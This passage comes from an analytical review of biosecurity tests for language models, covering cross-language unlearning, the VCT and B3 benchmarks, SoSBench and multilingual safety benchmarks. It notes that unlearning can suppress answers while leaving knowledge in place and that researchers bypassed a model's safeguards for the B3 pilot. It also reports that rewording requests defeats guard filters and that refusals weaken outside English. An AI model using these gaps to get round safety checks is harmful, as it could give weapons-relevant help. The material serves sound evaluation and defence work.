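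removal = (P(learned) − P(unlearned)) / (P(learned) − P(never learned))

Suppose the model that learned a fact gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50 in Hausa, and the model that never saw it gives 0.10. If the unlearned model gives 0.30, removal in Hausa is 50%. The average results, in per cent, were as follows:

| Measure | RMU | SimNPO | GradDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal in the training language | 100.2 | 97.2 | 99.7 |
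| Removal with only the question translated | 91.1 | 91.0 | 96.4 |
| Removal with question and answer translated | 63.5 | 81.8 | 110.5 |
| Other languages with at least 90% removal | 18.0 | 30.0 | 71.1 |
| Access left in the worst language | 75.4 | 49.2 | 26.2 |

RMU appeared to work perfectly in the language where the researchers applied it, but it reached 90% removal in only 18% of the other languages. In the worst language, three quarters of the gain remained. GradDiff did better across languages, but its average removal of 110.5% means it pushed the correct answers below the level of a model that had never seen them. Forgetting alone would not cause this, so the method may be suppressing answers more broadly.

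Knowledge was hard to remove mostly in low-resource languages, but also in Russian and Chinese. Removal could also fail when only the script of the question changed. In one example, Skow and colleagues tried to remove a fact using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 for that form of the question, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when they asked it in the normal Hindi script. Unlearning seems to have blocked the answer to one form of the question without removing the fact from the model.

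These percentages can make the problem look worse than it is in languages where the model had learned little. After learning the facts in one language, the models could clearly access them in only about half of the others. If learning the facts raises the probability of a correct answer in some language from 0.01 to 0.03 and unlearning doesn't lower it, removal is 0%, but the model is still very unlikely to give the answer.

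The same experiment suggests that multiple-choice tests overstate what a model could tell someone in another language. Teaching a model the facts raised the probability of a correct answer by 0.47 on average when only the question was in another language, but by 0.09 when the answer had to be in that language too. A model taking a translated WMDP would need to understand the question and options but would answer with a single letter, so it could pass in Hausa without being able to explain the subject in Hausa.

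Skow and colleagues found that unlearning in every language did more damage to other facts and to the models' ability to write in different languages. They instead developed a way to choose a few languages from which removal should spread well. In a test with English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili, they applied unlearning in three languages and measured the remaining access in the other three. Choosing well reduced this by 8% to 27% compared with an average choice, but 27% to 45% of the original gain remained.

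Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu studied which layers of a language model to change. Models process text in a series of layers, and research suggests that the middle ones represent meaning in a form that different languages share. Li and colleagues applied RMU to Llama 3.1 using chemistry questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. A change near the last layer had almost no effect, and English accuracy stayed at 86%. A change near the first layer reduced chemistry accuracy to 2% or less in all seven languages, but it also reduced accuracy on history and law from 58% to 1% in German and from 62% to 0% in Italian. A model that had lost only its chemistry knowledge would still score about 25% on chemistry by guessing, so this one had probably stopped giving usable answers.

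They report that changing a middle layer worked much better, removing nearly all the targeted knowledge in up to 12 languages after training on three, with little damage to other knowledge. If other teams can reproduce this, the poor transfer that Skow and colleagues measured may be a weakness of current methods rather than a permanent feature of multilingual models.

Averages for each language can also hide how much knowledge is left overall. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, using 200 invented people and ten languages. Suppose a model has unlearned 100 facts but still answers 10 of them in each language. The average removal is 90% whether those are the same 10 facts every time or a different 10 in each language, but in the second case someone who asks in all ten languages can recover all 100 facts instead of only 10. Hwang and colleagues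 therefore propose counting the facts that a model has forgotten in one language but can still answer in another.

### How far this applies to WMDP

The 18% figure can't be applied directly to unlearning WMDP biology in English, because Skow and colleagues taught small models a limited set of facts in one language shortly before removing them. A model normally learns biology during its main training, from many papers and textbooks that state the same facts in different ways. Some of that text is in Chinese, Russian and other languages, which could make the knowledge harder to remove by training in English alone. Shared scientific terms and formulas, however, could help removal spread across languages. The high-school chemistry results are closer to WMDP in this respect, but they cover only one model at the two depths described above.

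The finding is a good reason not to assume that a low English score after unlearning means a low score in other languages. Yi 34B scored 30.9% on the biology questions after unlearning, which shows that it can no longer answer them in English. Its score on the same questions in Hindi could be equally low or close to what it was before unlearning.

A researcher could find out by translating WMDP and testing a model before and after unlearning in both languages. Bad translations would be less of a problem than they are when comparing languages directly, because the same spoiled questions would appear in both tests. For each language, the researcher would calculate how much of the score above guessing had disappeared:

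share removed = (score before − score after) / (score before − 0.25)

Unanswerable questions don't change this fraction if the model guesses on them both times, because they shrink the top and bottom by the same proportion. In English, the share removed is 89% for Zephyr 7B and 88% for Yi 34B. A similar figure in Hindi would mean that the removal had carried over, while a much lower one would mean that the English score had overstated how much was removed.

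## The Virology Capabilities Test and the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark

WMDP tests what a model knows about subjects closely related to weapons. Someone trying to make a weapon would probably also need help with failed experiments and with practical decisions that biology exams don't cover. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of laboratory problems that working virologists have run into. The questions in the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3) are based on what an attacker would want to know at each stage of an attack.

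### How VCT works

SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. It has 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Each question describes a situation in a virology laboratory and asks what went wrong or what to do next. A similar question about baking might include a photograph of a sunken loaf, the recipe, and a list of possible explanations.

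According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists with an average of just under six years of research experience contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts checked and edited each question in a double-blind review, and SecureBio dropped questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. It also left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

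In the recommended format, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Random guessing scores far below the 25% it scores on WMDP, because four statements allow 15 possible selections and ten allow 1,023.

The rule also makes a low score look worse than it is. Suppose every question had six statements and a model judged each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. Its expected score would be:

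score = p⁶

On the 2026 version of the test, the best model scored roughly 57% and the human experts roughly 21%. A model that judged 91% of the statements correctly would score 57%, and a person who judged 77% correctly would score 21%. The model did outperform the experts, but the experts' low score is consistent with judging most of the statements correctly.

### Experts and models on VCT

SecureBio gave virologists questions in the areas where they said they were most competent, and let them use the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 had the best score at launch, 43.8% on the whole test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6%.

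The 22.1% and the 43.8% come from different sets of questions, since no expert took the whole test. SecureBio therefore also compared each expert with the models on that expert's own questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked at the 81st percentile and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the 75th, both behind o3. By this measure, the first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before the VCT results were available.

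SecureBio was surprised that the experts did so badly. It attributes this to the answer keys, which record what a few virologists agreed on, something individual experts are not very good at predicting. Models are trained on papers, forums and patents from the whole field, so they may predict this agreement better. This seems plausible, but part of a model's lead could then come from predicting the majority view, which isn't always right. SecureBio also found a few cases where models' answers consistently differed from the key, and it doesn't assume that the key was right.

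By July 2026 SecureBio had a second version of the test, VCT-V2, with 279 questions. Reflection AI ran 13 open-weight models on its 107 questions without images. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, Inkling 1T scored 55.5%, and Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 52%. Experts scored 21.1% on the same questions. Because the subset is small, each score has a margin of error of about nine points. The differences among the leading models could therefore be due to chance, but their lead over the experts is much too large for that.

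The comparison shows that anyone can now download a model that beats specialists on this kind of question, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. The difference between 43.8% and 56.4% does not measure a year's progress, because the questions have changed and the newer result leaves out the images. The comparison also includes no closed models, which could score higher.

### What a high VCT score means for risk

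AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) argues from the launch results that the probability of a deliberate release grows by orders of magnitude if models give hundreds of millions of people the skills of virologists from top programmes. It estimates that there are a few hundred such virologists and says none of them has been inclined to start a pandemic.

This inference holds only if access to a model that can troubleshoot is close to having the skill. SecureBio raises the objection that a person needs some expertise to ask such a detailed question. It accepts this "to some degree" but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where an expert would get stuck.

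That reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a VCT question comes from an expert who has already picked out the details that matter. The trials with novices test much more directly whether beginners can pick out those details themselves. SecureBio says that every technique in the test is a standard one that researchers use daily, and that VCT "does not measure hazardousness per se".

Refusals also make VCT scores harder to interpret. Reflection AI counts any response that does not match the answer key as wrong, including a refusal, and does not report refusals on VCT separately. A model that would get 60% of the questions right but refuses a quarter of them at random scores 45%, the same as a model that answers every question and gets 45% right. Reflection AI does report refusals for a different SecureBio test, World-Class Biology. Beam refused 4.9% of those questions and scored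 37.9%, or 39.8% with refusals excluded. The difference is small there, but it could be large for a more cautious model, or in a language where the same model refuses more often.

### How B3 gets from an attack to a question

Two American companies, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, developed B3 and described it in three papers in December 2025. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) criticize tests such as WMDP for being long lists of unconnected questions. A model could fail 75% of the questions and still give fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task in the 25% it gets right. They also argue that existing tests barely cover low-skilled attackers, who are more likely to attempt an attack, or the parts of an attack that aren't biology.

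The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark instead uses a hierarchy that divides broad categories of activity into elements, then tasks, then queries (what an attacker would want to know), and finally prompts (the words typed into a model). If the activity were baking, for example, a category might be making the dough, an element its first rise, and a task checking that the yeast is alive. A query for that task could be "How can you tell if yeast is dead?", and a prompt might describe yeast that hasn't foamed after ten minutes in warm water and ask for step-by-step advice.

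Ten biosecurity experts helped draw up nine categories and 27 elements, which range from deciding to seek a biological weapon to avoiding discovery. They then listed 117 tasks, leaving out tasks common to all terrorism. For each task, they recorded whether it was essential and how much a language model might help.

Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology, mostly graduate students, wrote 2,991 queries. At least three people worked on each task, including one expert, and five worked on tasks where a model might help a great deal. The researchers merged duplicates and removed queries that were incomprehensible, easy to answer without AI, or about terrorism in general, which left 1,361. About 30% of these concern choices made before any laboratory work, such as whether to use a biological weapon.

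### Screening out what a search engine can answer

Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) then turned the queries into prompts in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*. They collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts from people writing them online, from existing benchmarks, and from red teaming, in which participants play attackers. After removing duplicates and checking quality and uplift, they kept 1,010.

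The most distinctive part of B3 is its check for uplift, in which the researchers tried to answer candidate prompts with ordinary search tools and kept those that search could not easily answer. A prompt could qualify if the information might not be on the web, if answering it required analysis beyond a simple search, if finding all the information could take hours, or if the search gave a wrong answer. A good response to one of these prompts should give a user something that a search engine would not. WMDP has no such filter, so a model can score well on it by repeating information that anyone could look up.

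The filter also makes B3 depend on the language of the searches, presumably English. B3 leaves out any question that an English search answers quickly, even if a Hausa search would find nothing. Translating the 1,010 prompts into Hausa would not restore those questions. Researchers would have to repeat the search step in Hausa, starting from the 7,000 candidates.

### The pilot run

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tested one open model on B3, which they don't name because it refused so rarely. They used methods to bypass the model's safeguards so that they would have more answers to grade. The 8.1% refusal rate therefore does not show how often it would refuse ordinary users. After the researchers discarded answers that made no sense, 942 remained.

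Because B3 prompts are open-ended and have no answer key, people grade the responses. Fifteen experts rated them from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness, and the danger of making the answer public. They also rated how novel each answer was and how likely a user would be to accept it. The researchers took the median rating for each answer, discarded ratings far from it, and recalculated the median. They say this changed the medians by less than 2%, but they give no measure of how closely the experts agreed.

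The answers were mostly accurate but incomplete. They averaged 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for danger. About 88% of answers scored at least 6 for accuracy, 42% for completeness and 18% for danger. One answer in ten scored at least 6 on all three scales, and one in a hundred scored at least 8. Ackerman and colleagues conclude that the model poses "a relatively low level of biosecurity risk" and give it an overall grade of B+ or A–, depending on the threshold.

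Some of their figures need care. They combine the ratings into a single risk score, which the paper prints as:

risk = (1 − acceptance penalty) × (1 + novelty boost) × (5 × danger) × (accuracy × completeness / 2)

With the average ratings, the last two brackets come to about 17 each. Multiplying them gives roughly 300, far above the paper's average risk score of 33 and its thresholds for concern of 55 and 70. Adding them gives 34.5, so the formula should probably add the brackets. The score would then run from 0 to 100 before the adjustments for novelty and acceptance, and an accurate and complete answer with a danger rating of only 2, which the scale describes as "almost certainly safe", would score 60 and exceed the lower threshold.

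The paper also reports the share of answers that were either dangerous or both accurate and complete, using a score of 6 as the cut-off. It gives 47.6% overall but 76% to 94% for the nine categories, and an overall rate can't be lower than the rate in every category. The overall figure is probably the correct one, because only 18% of answers met the cut-off for danger and 42% met it for completeness, so at most 60% could have met the condition.

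None of this affects the simpler result that 10% of the answers passed on all three scales. Whether that is reassuring depends on which answers passed, because by the researchers' own argument about WMDP, a small share of good answers could matter a great deal if they all belonged to one task. They break the results down by category and find no drastic differences, but a letter grade for the whole model doesn't show whether its good answers are concentrated in one task, which is the pattern they designed B3 to find.

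The evidence also doesn't fully support their use of "uplift". The search step and the ratings suggest that some of the model's answers were better than what a search would find, but no one in the study tried to use them.

### Where the two tests differ

VCT covers viruses and B3 covers bacteria, and they also differ in what they treat as a threat. SecureBio worries about models giving expert help with dual-use laboratory methods, so its questions can avoid the most dangerous material. Ackerman and colleagues include bacteria with a history as weapons. They argue that models learn about these bacteria from unusual sources, with less text on laboratory work and more on past weapons programmes, so testing with a harmless substitute might give a misleading score. SecureBio has since moved somewhat closer to this approach with the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on which Beam came first. The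 test's 100 questions concern pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons.

Virologists wrote all of VCT's questions, which suits a test of virology but means the questions are ones experts would ask. B3 included non-experts among its question writers for this reason. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody involved had ever planned a biological attack, so even the non-experts were guessing at what an attacker would ask. The affiliations they list are also all American or British, and someone working in another language, with different suppliers and different authorities to avoid, might ask different questions.

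Secrecy is a bigger problem for B3 than for VCT. VCT has a public leaderboard and at least one published example question. For B3, Ackerman and colleagues publish the outline of their hierarchy but withhold details of the later categories, and they restrict the ordered list of tasks to vetted users because it could serve as a plan. The pilot model is also anonymous, so outsiders have almost nothing to check the result against. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* makes a related criticism of a private 33-question weapons test in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.

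 The 2025 paper argues that a single example question would tell readers a good deal while keeping most of the benefits of secrecy.

In B3, the final risk score falls as the refusal rate rises, and the researchers expect a safe model to refuse most of the prompts. They also report the refusal rate separately. A refusal lowers the score on VCT too, but there it looks like ignorance, so a developer who uses VCT needs a separate refusal test. The safety framework of xAI, which makes the Grok models, has both. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework as listing VCT and WMDP among its tests, but to meet xAI's limit for release, a model must answer fewer than one in 20 of a private set of restricted biology and chemistry queries.

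### Biology has more tests than chemistry

Neither VCT nor B3 includes chemistry, and WMDP has about three biology questions for every chemistry question. Biology has also gained several tests in 2026, including *BioSecBench-Refusal* and *ABC-Bench*. *BioSecBench-Refusal* has 107 tasks written by 14 experts. Some of the tasks are routine research, and some have a hazard hidden in the attached data that a model can notice only by analysing the files. *ABC-Bench* gives models software tools and tests them on tasks that correspond to steps on a path to harm. In Reflection AI's tests, three of the 13 open-weight models passed every attempt at one of the DNA-design tasks in *ABC-Bench*.

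The chemistry test closest in size is part of *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a set of 3,000 harmful requests in six scientific fields. Chemistry and biology have 500 requests each, but the chemistry requests focus on explosives. The researchers started from substances with the highest ratings for both flammability and instability in a fire-safety standard, then looked up their other names and formulas in a chemical database. CBRNE classifies explosives separately from chemical weapons, so a model's responses to these requests provide little evidence of how it would respond to requests about chemical weapons.

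The prompts were also produced very differently from VCT's questions. Jiang and colleagues put the substance names into templates, partly drawn from an older set of harmful requests, and had GPT-4o-mini write variations. They kept a prompt only if at least one of three small models gave a harmful answer to it. This filter probably raises the scores, because it removes requests that even weakly trained models refuse.

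GPT-5 judged whether each answer broke a detailed usage policy. The table gives the percentage of answers that broke it for some of the study's 26 general-purpose models, and the average for all 26. The table includes pharmacology because many of its prompts are questions about how to make controlled drugs, which is also chemistry.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Pharmacology |
|---|---|---|---|
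| GPT-5 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 41.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14.6 | 12.8 | 28.8 |
| o3 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 42.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.4 | 31.4 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 96.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.6 | 60.0 | 91.6 |
| Average of 26 models | 46 | 42 | 68 |

Most models from 2025 were about as willing to answer the chemistry prompts as the biology ones, but much more willing to answer the pharmacology prompts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that earlier safety tests had covered pharmacology less. If they are right, limited testing can lead to weak refusals, which would be a reason to worry about chemical weapons and about languages that few tests include.

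SOSBench does not test whether the chemistry in an answer would work. A chemistry test as deep as VCT would need questions about failed syntheses written by chemists, a strict scoring rule, and a comparison with specialists in their own areas. SOSBench has none of these, and WMDP's chemistry questions are closer to exam questions. So the evidence that models outperform specialists at solving practical problems comes from biology, and it may not apply to chemistry. A model that has learned the virology literature has not necessarily learned as much about making and handling toxic chemicals.

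### The language of the tests

The published questions and prompts from VCT, B3 and SOSBench are in English. SecureBio and Reflection AI mention no version of VCT in another language, and the papers on B3's pilot and on SOSBench report no results in other languages.

VCT is scored strictly, so one mistranslated statement can spoil a whole question. Many of its images would need no translation, so text and image questions might lose accuracy at different rates. SOSBench would be easier to translate because its chemical formulas could stay as they are, although Jiang and colleagues note that the regulations behind it are mostly American or international and may not match other countries' laws.

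B3 has a version with blanks in place of the bacterium, the city and the US state. Researchers could do part of the transcreation by filling the city and state blanks with Korean places. They would still need experts who can grade long answers in Korean, and they would have to run new searches to find which questions someone can already answer with a Korean search engine.

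## How much biology and chemistry is tested in other languages

WMDP has 1,273 biology questions in English, and B3 has 1,010 prompts. Counting papers is one way to look for comparable material in other languages. Yong and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers that mention safety in their abstracts, all from the main language-processing conferences, and recorded the languages and topics each one studied. This count shows where researchers put their effort, but a paper on safety in Hindi may be entirely about insults, so finding out how much chemistry has been tested in Hindi requires looking at the contents of the benchmarks.

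### Seven multilingual benchmarks

Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum, while people speak more than 7,000. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety, one of the earliest of these benchmarks. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is larger and includes Hungarian and Malay. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws its requests from AI laws and guidelines, and software can update *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) as governments write new rules. The table also includes MultiJail, PolyGuardPrompts (published with a safety filter for 17 languages) and AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons.

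| Benchmark | Languages | Items | How the items were made | Biological or chemical weapons category | Items in that category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 10 | about 3,000 | Translated from English | Not stated | Not stated |
| XSafety | 10 | 28,000 | Mostly Chinese originals, machine-translated and then corrected by translators | None | – |
| LinguaSafe | 12 | 45,000 | Translation, transcreation and native text from the web | None among its five main domains | Not stated |
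| PolyGuardPrompts | 17 | Not stated | Mainly translated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AILuminate | 3, with 5 more planned | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated (12 harm areas) | Not stated |
| AIR-BENCH Live | 4 | 2,680 in the published test | Models write in English, then translate | Weapons in general | Not stated |
| BabelSafe | 12, with French in two versions | 51,000 | Models write in each language | None in at least six of its 13 lists | Not stated |

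Ning and colleagues describe MultiJail without listing its categories, Zhao and colleagues do the same for PolyGuardPrompts, and the Forum gives only the number of AILuminate's harm areas. These three sets may well contain some weapons prompts, since the Forum calls multilingual coverage of CBRN risks limited rather than absent.

The main results for the other four sets include no separate score for biological or chemical weapons in any language, even though the sets together hold more than 120,000 items. ROK-FORTRESS, which gives models weapons requests in Korean, is a rare exception.

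### Where the categories come from

People who build multilingual benchmarks usually start from an existing list of harms. If that list was made for another purpose, it may leave out weapons, as XThreatBench's did. Wang and colleagues took 13 of XSafety's 14 safety issues from a Chinese test set. Seven are subjects such as insults, mental health and privacy, and six are ways of steering a model towards a bad answer. The 14th, from an English set, covers common sense about physical safety. Their example question is whether antifreeze or a blanket is the unsafe way to keep warm, which is about as close to chemistry as the printed examples get.

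To build BabelSafe, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 extract rules from 17 laws, bills and guidelines in their original languages, and models then wrote requests that break each rule. BabelSafe's coverage of a language therefore depends on what governments have written about AI. There are 157 rules for Chinese, 20 for Korean and 10 for Turkish. Many of them tell companies how to run an AI system, for example by keeping records or having a person supervise it. The Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish lists have no category for biological or chemical weapons. The closest match in those lists is a single rule about autonomous weapons and military use, from a Brazilian bill.

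LinguaSafe could have some weapons items, because a request about a weapon would fit under "Crimes & Illegal Activities" or "Harm & Misuse". Ning and colleagues divide its five domains into 23 subtypes but report results only by domain, so a reader cannot separate the results for weapons from those for other crimes, such as burglary.

The way they collected items also makes it unlikely that many concern biology or chemistry. For the native part, they gathered text from forums and social media and used two safety classifiers to select what was harmful. People post hate speech on these sites every day, but few would ask there how to use a toxic chemical, and the classifiers might discard such a question if it were politely worded, as XThreatBench's toxicity filter would.

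For the transcreated part, a language model revised the translations, and it was instructed to output a fixed sentence if it considered a prompt too dangerous to handle. Weapons requests are presumably among the most likely to get that response. Ning and colleagues don't say how many prompts they lost this way. They also redacted high-risk entries from the public version.

BabelSafe has little about weapons, but another of its results is relevant to them. It tests guard models, separate programs that label a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. Zhao and colleagues wrote direct requests that broke a rule, then reworded them as professional or bureaucratic enquiries with the same aim. Llama Guard 3 8B, a filter from Meta, caught 34% of the direct requests but only 3% of the reworded ones. The detection rate of PolyGuard's filter fell from 67% to 21%. These filters were not specifically meant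 to detect breaches of AI law, which partly explains the low figures. But the aim of each request stayed the same, so much of the fall must come from the wording. A technical question about a pathogen would normally be worded in a similar way already.

### AIR-BENCH Live

AIR-BENCH Live is the only one of the seven with a published score for weapons. It succeeds AIR-BENCH 2024, an English benchmark that sorted the risks named in government and company policies into a four-level hierarchy. The new version has 335 risks at the lowest level.

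For each risk, GPT-5.4-mini writes eight candidate prompts, using a different invented persona for each to vary the phrasing. GPT-5.4 criticises each prompt, and GPT-5.4-mini rewrites it. Five prompts are kept, and GPT-5.4-mini also makes a version of each that opens with an appeal to authority. Qwen 3.7-plus then translates all of these into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, and GPT-5.4 checks that the translations preserve the meaning. A person can review the prompts at several points, but the software can also run without human review.

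In the published test, Naphade and colleagues used two prompts for each risk in each language, one plain and one with the appeal to authority. That makes 670 prompts per language and 2,680 in total. GPT-5.4-mini scored each answer 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance, so a higher score means a more cautious model.

They compare each model's English score with its score on all four languages. This makes the effect of language look smaller than it is, because a quarter of the prompts behind the second score are the English ones. Each language has the same number of prompts, so the average for the other three is:

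score in the other three = (4 × score in all four − English score) / 3

Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.65 in English and averages 0.53 across all four languages, including English. Its average in Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese is (4 × 0.53 − 0.65) / 3 = 0.49, so its drop from English is 0.16 instead of the published 0.12. The table gives the same calculation for the 12 models that answered for themselves, and their published scores for "Weapon Usage & Development".

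| Model | English | All four languages | Other three (calculated) | Weapons, all four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
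| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Mistral Large | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-235B are clearly less cautious in other languages than in English. Naphade and colleagues find the Qwen result notable because Qwen's developers designed it for many languages from the start. Most of the other differences are small enough to be chance, since a gap of up to about 0.05 doesn't mean much with 670 English prompts. The two DeepSeek models score slightly higher in the other languages than in English.

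On average, the 12 models score about 0.04 lower when the language changes. In English, they score about 0.07 lower on the new prompts than on the 2024 ones, and Kimi K2 scores 0.19 lower. As with XThreatBench, the wording of a request seems to matter at least as much as its language.

That comparison holds only for Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, which all have plenty of training text. The benchmark includes no low-resource language. An average of three languages can also hide a low score in one of them. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash would average 0.49 if it scored 0.60 in both Spanish and Portuguese but 0.27 in Japanese.

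The weapons scores are even harder to interpret, because Naphade and colleagues do not break them down by language. Gemini 2.5 Flash would get its weapons score of 0.62 if language made no difference, or if it refused every English prompt about weapons and averaged 0.49 in the other languages. The overall scores don't show which is the case, since most of the models treat weapons differently from other subjects. Nine of the 12 are more cautious about weapons than they are overall, while DeepSeek V3.2 scores 0.27 on weapons and 0.52 overall.

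The results also don't divide the weapons category into biological, chemical and other weapons. A breakdown would not help much, because each of the 335 risks has only two prompts in each language. If one of those risks were biological weapons and a model refused both prompts in Japanese, its true rate of answering such requests could still be above 75%.

Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.00 in every category and language because filters on the companies' servers blocked all 2,680 prompts before they reached the models. The scores show that a filter can work as well in Japanese as in English, at least on openly harmful prompts, but not what either model would do if a request got past the filter. The Forum's brief recommends testing the model and the finished product separately for this reason, since a developer whose product fails in Japanese needs to know whether to retrain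 the model or fix the filter. The test also has no harmless prompts, and a filter that blocks requests about everything from weapons to cheating in exams may also block many legitimate questions.

### What developers test, and in which language

English is a sensible language for capability tests, which developers run to find the most a model can do, but a poor one for refusal tests, which they run to find the weakest point in the model's safeguards.

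Capability tests in developers' reports rely heavily on English material. Meta and Amazon reported WMDP scores, and Reflection AI used WMDP's chemistry questions and SecureBio's virology questions. A model that cannot answer a virology question in English will rarely answer it in Hausa, so an English score is usually close to the model's best. But the Forum points out that some technical knowledge is found mainly in publications and communities that use other languages, and a model may retrieve it more easily when the question is in the same language. English tests could then understate what the model knows. Nobody has measured how often this happens for biology or chemistry, but it seems more likely for material from a source such as an old Russian research programme than for modern molecular biology, much of which appears in English.

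To test refusals, Reflection AI used the English prompts from BioTIER. This is a more serious limitation, because developers have concentrated their safety training on English. When Wang and colleagues tested models from 2023, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of XSafety's English prompts, 8.1% of the Chinese ones and 37.4% of the Bengali ones. AIR-BENCH Live suggests that the gap is now small for many models in high-resource languages, but the worst results are probably still in languages other than English.

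Some developers release models that can read far more languages than any benchmark covers. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre trained the first version of Apertus, an open model, on text in over 1,000 languages. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which the team tested by hand before release on nine subjects, including CBRNE weapons, offensive cybersecurity and harmful health advice. A person testing by hand can follow up on a suspicious answer, which a fixed list of prompts does not allow, but can only judge answers in languages she reads. No team can read all the languages the first version was trained on, and PolyGuardPrompts, which has the most languages of the seven benchmarks, would cover fewer than 2% of them.

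Governments have tested other languages on a larger scale. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint exercise with government bodies from Japan, Kenya, France, the UK and elsewhere, in which they translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. The Forum reports that safeguards against attempts to get around a model's refusals were consistently the weakest, especially outside English. The exercise covered five categories of harm, and the Forum's account mentions neither biology nor chemistry. The exercise does show that official institutes in many countries can run the same test in their own languages, which would be useful if a weapons test were available.

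### Why so few tests exist

The Forum attributes the gap partly to a shortage of people. A multilingual weapons test needs authors and graders who know the science and are native speakers of the language. By comparison, organisers of another exercise in Singapore recruited over 350 people from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in models' answers in regional languages, and the participants found more than 1,000. Most native speakers can recognise an insulting stereotype, but far fewer could judge whether an answer in Telugu about a failed virology experiment is correct.

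This better explains the lack of such a test in Telugu or Hausa than in Chinese, Japanese or German, which many scientists speak natively. The amount of work is also manageable. BioTIER has 542 prompts, so versions in ten more languages would add 5,420 items, about an eighth of the size of LinguaSafe.

Money may matter more than the Forum's brief suggests, because a multilingual benchmark on insults or fraud is much cheaper to produce than one on virology. Wang and colleagues paid $3,000 for professional translators to proofread XSafety twice in nine languages. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop in one language, because experts had to write and check the questions.

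Translation can also expose private items to people and online services that nobody has vetted for handling dangerous material, so B3 and BioTIER's harmful prompts call for care. WMDP is already public, and a Spanish version would reveal little more, so sensitivity is little reason not to translate it. BioTIER's 144 harmless prompts would also be fairly safe to translate, and could be used to test whether a model refuses ordinary biology questions more often in Spanish.

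Export controls could be an obstacle even where there are plenty of experts. An American team may need legal advice before it shows its private questions to a virologist in Seoul. Korean scientists could avoid part of this problem by writing their own questions, but they would have to comply with Korea's rules, and their results would not be directly comparable with those from the English test.

The Forum also says that suitable test data are scarce in other languages. Developers can generate items with a model, translate existing ones, collect them from native speakers or have experts write them. BabelSafe relies on generation, XSafety on translation, and LinguaSafe partly on native text. Experts wrote VCT and much of B3, the tests with the most detailed biology. The multilingual benchmarks have therefore used the cheaper methods, which work badly for this subject.

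Another disadvantage of translation is that a model trained on the English questions may remember the answers when it is tested on the same questions in Korean. The Forum warns that this leakage is harder to detect across languages, and recommends private test sets that developers replace regularly.

### The Forum's proposal

The Forum wants weapons tests to measure uplift, not just refusal rates. That requires experts, studies with human participants and, among other things, a separate search baseline for each language. The Forum also wants tests to take account of local conditions. Suppose buying yeast requires a licence in one country but not in its neighbour. Advice to buy yeast is almost useless to an unlicensed baker in the first country, but it could be all that a baker in the second needs. A test that uses the same scoring rule in both countries would miss this difference.

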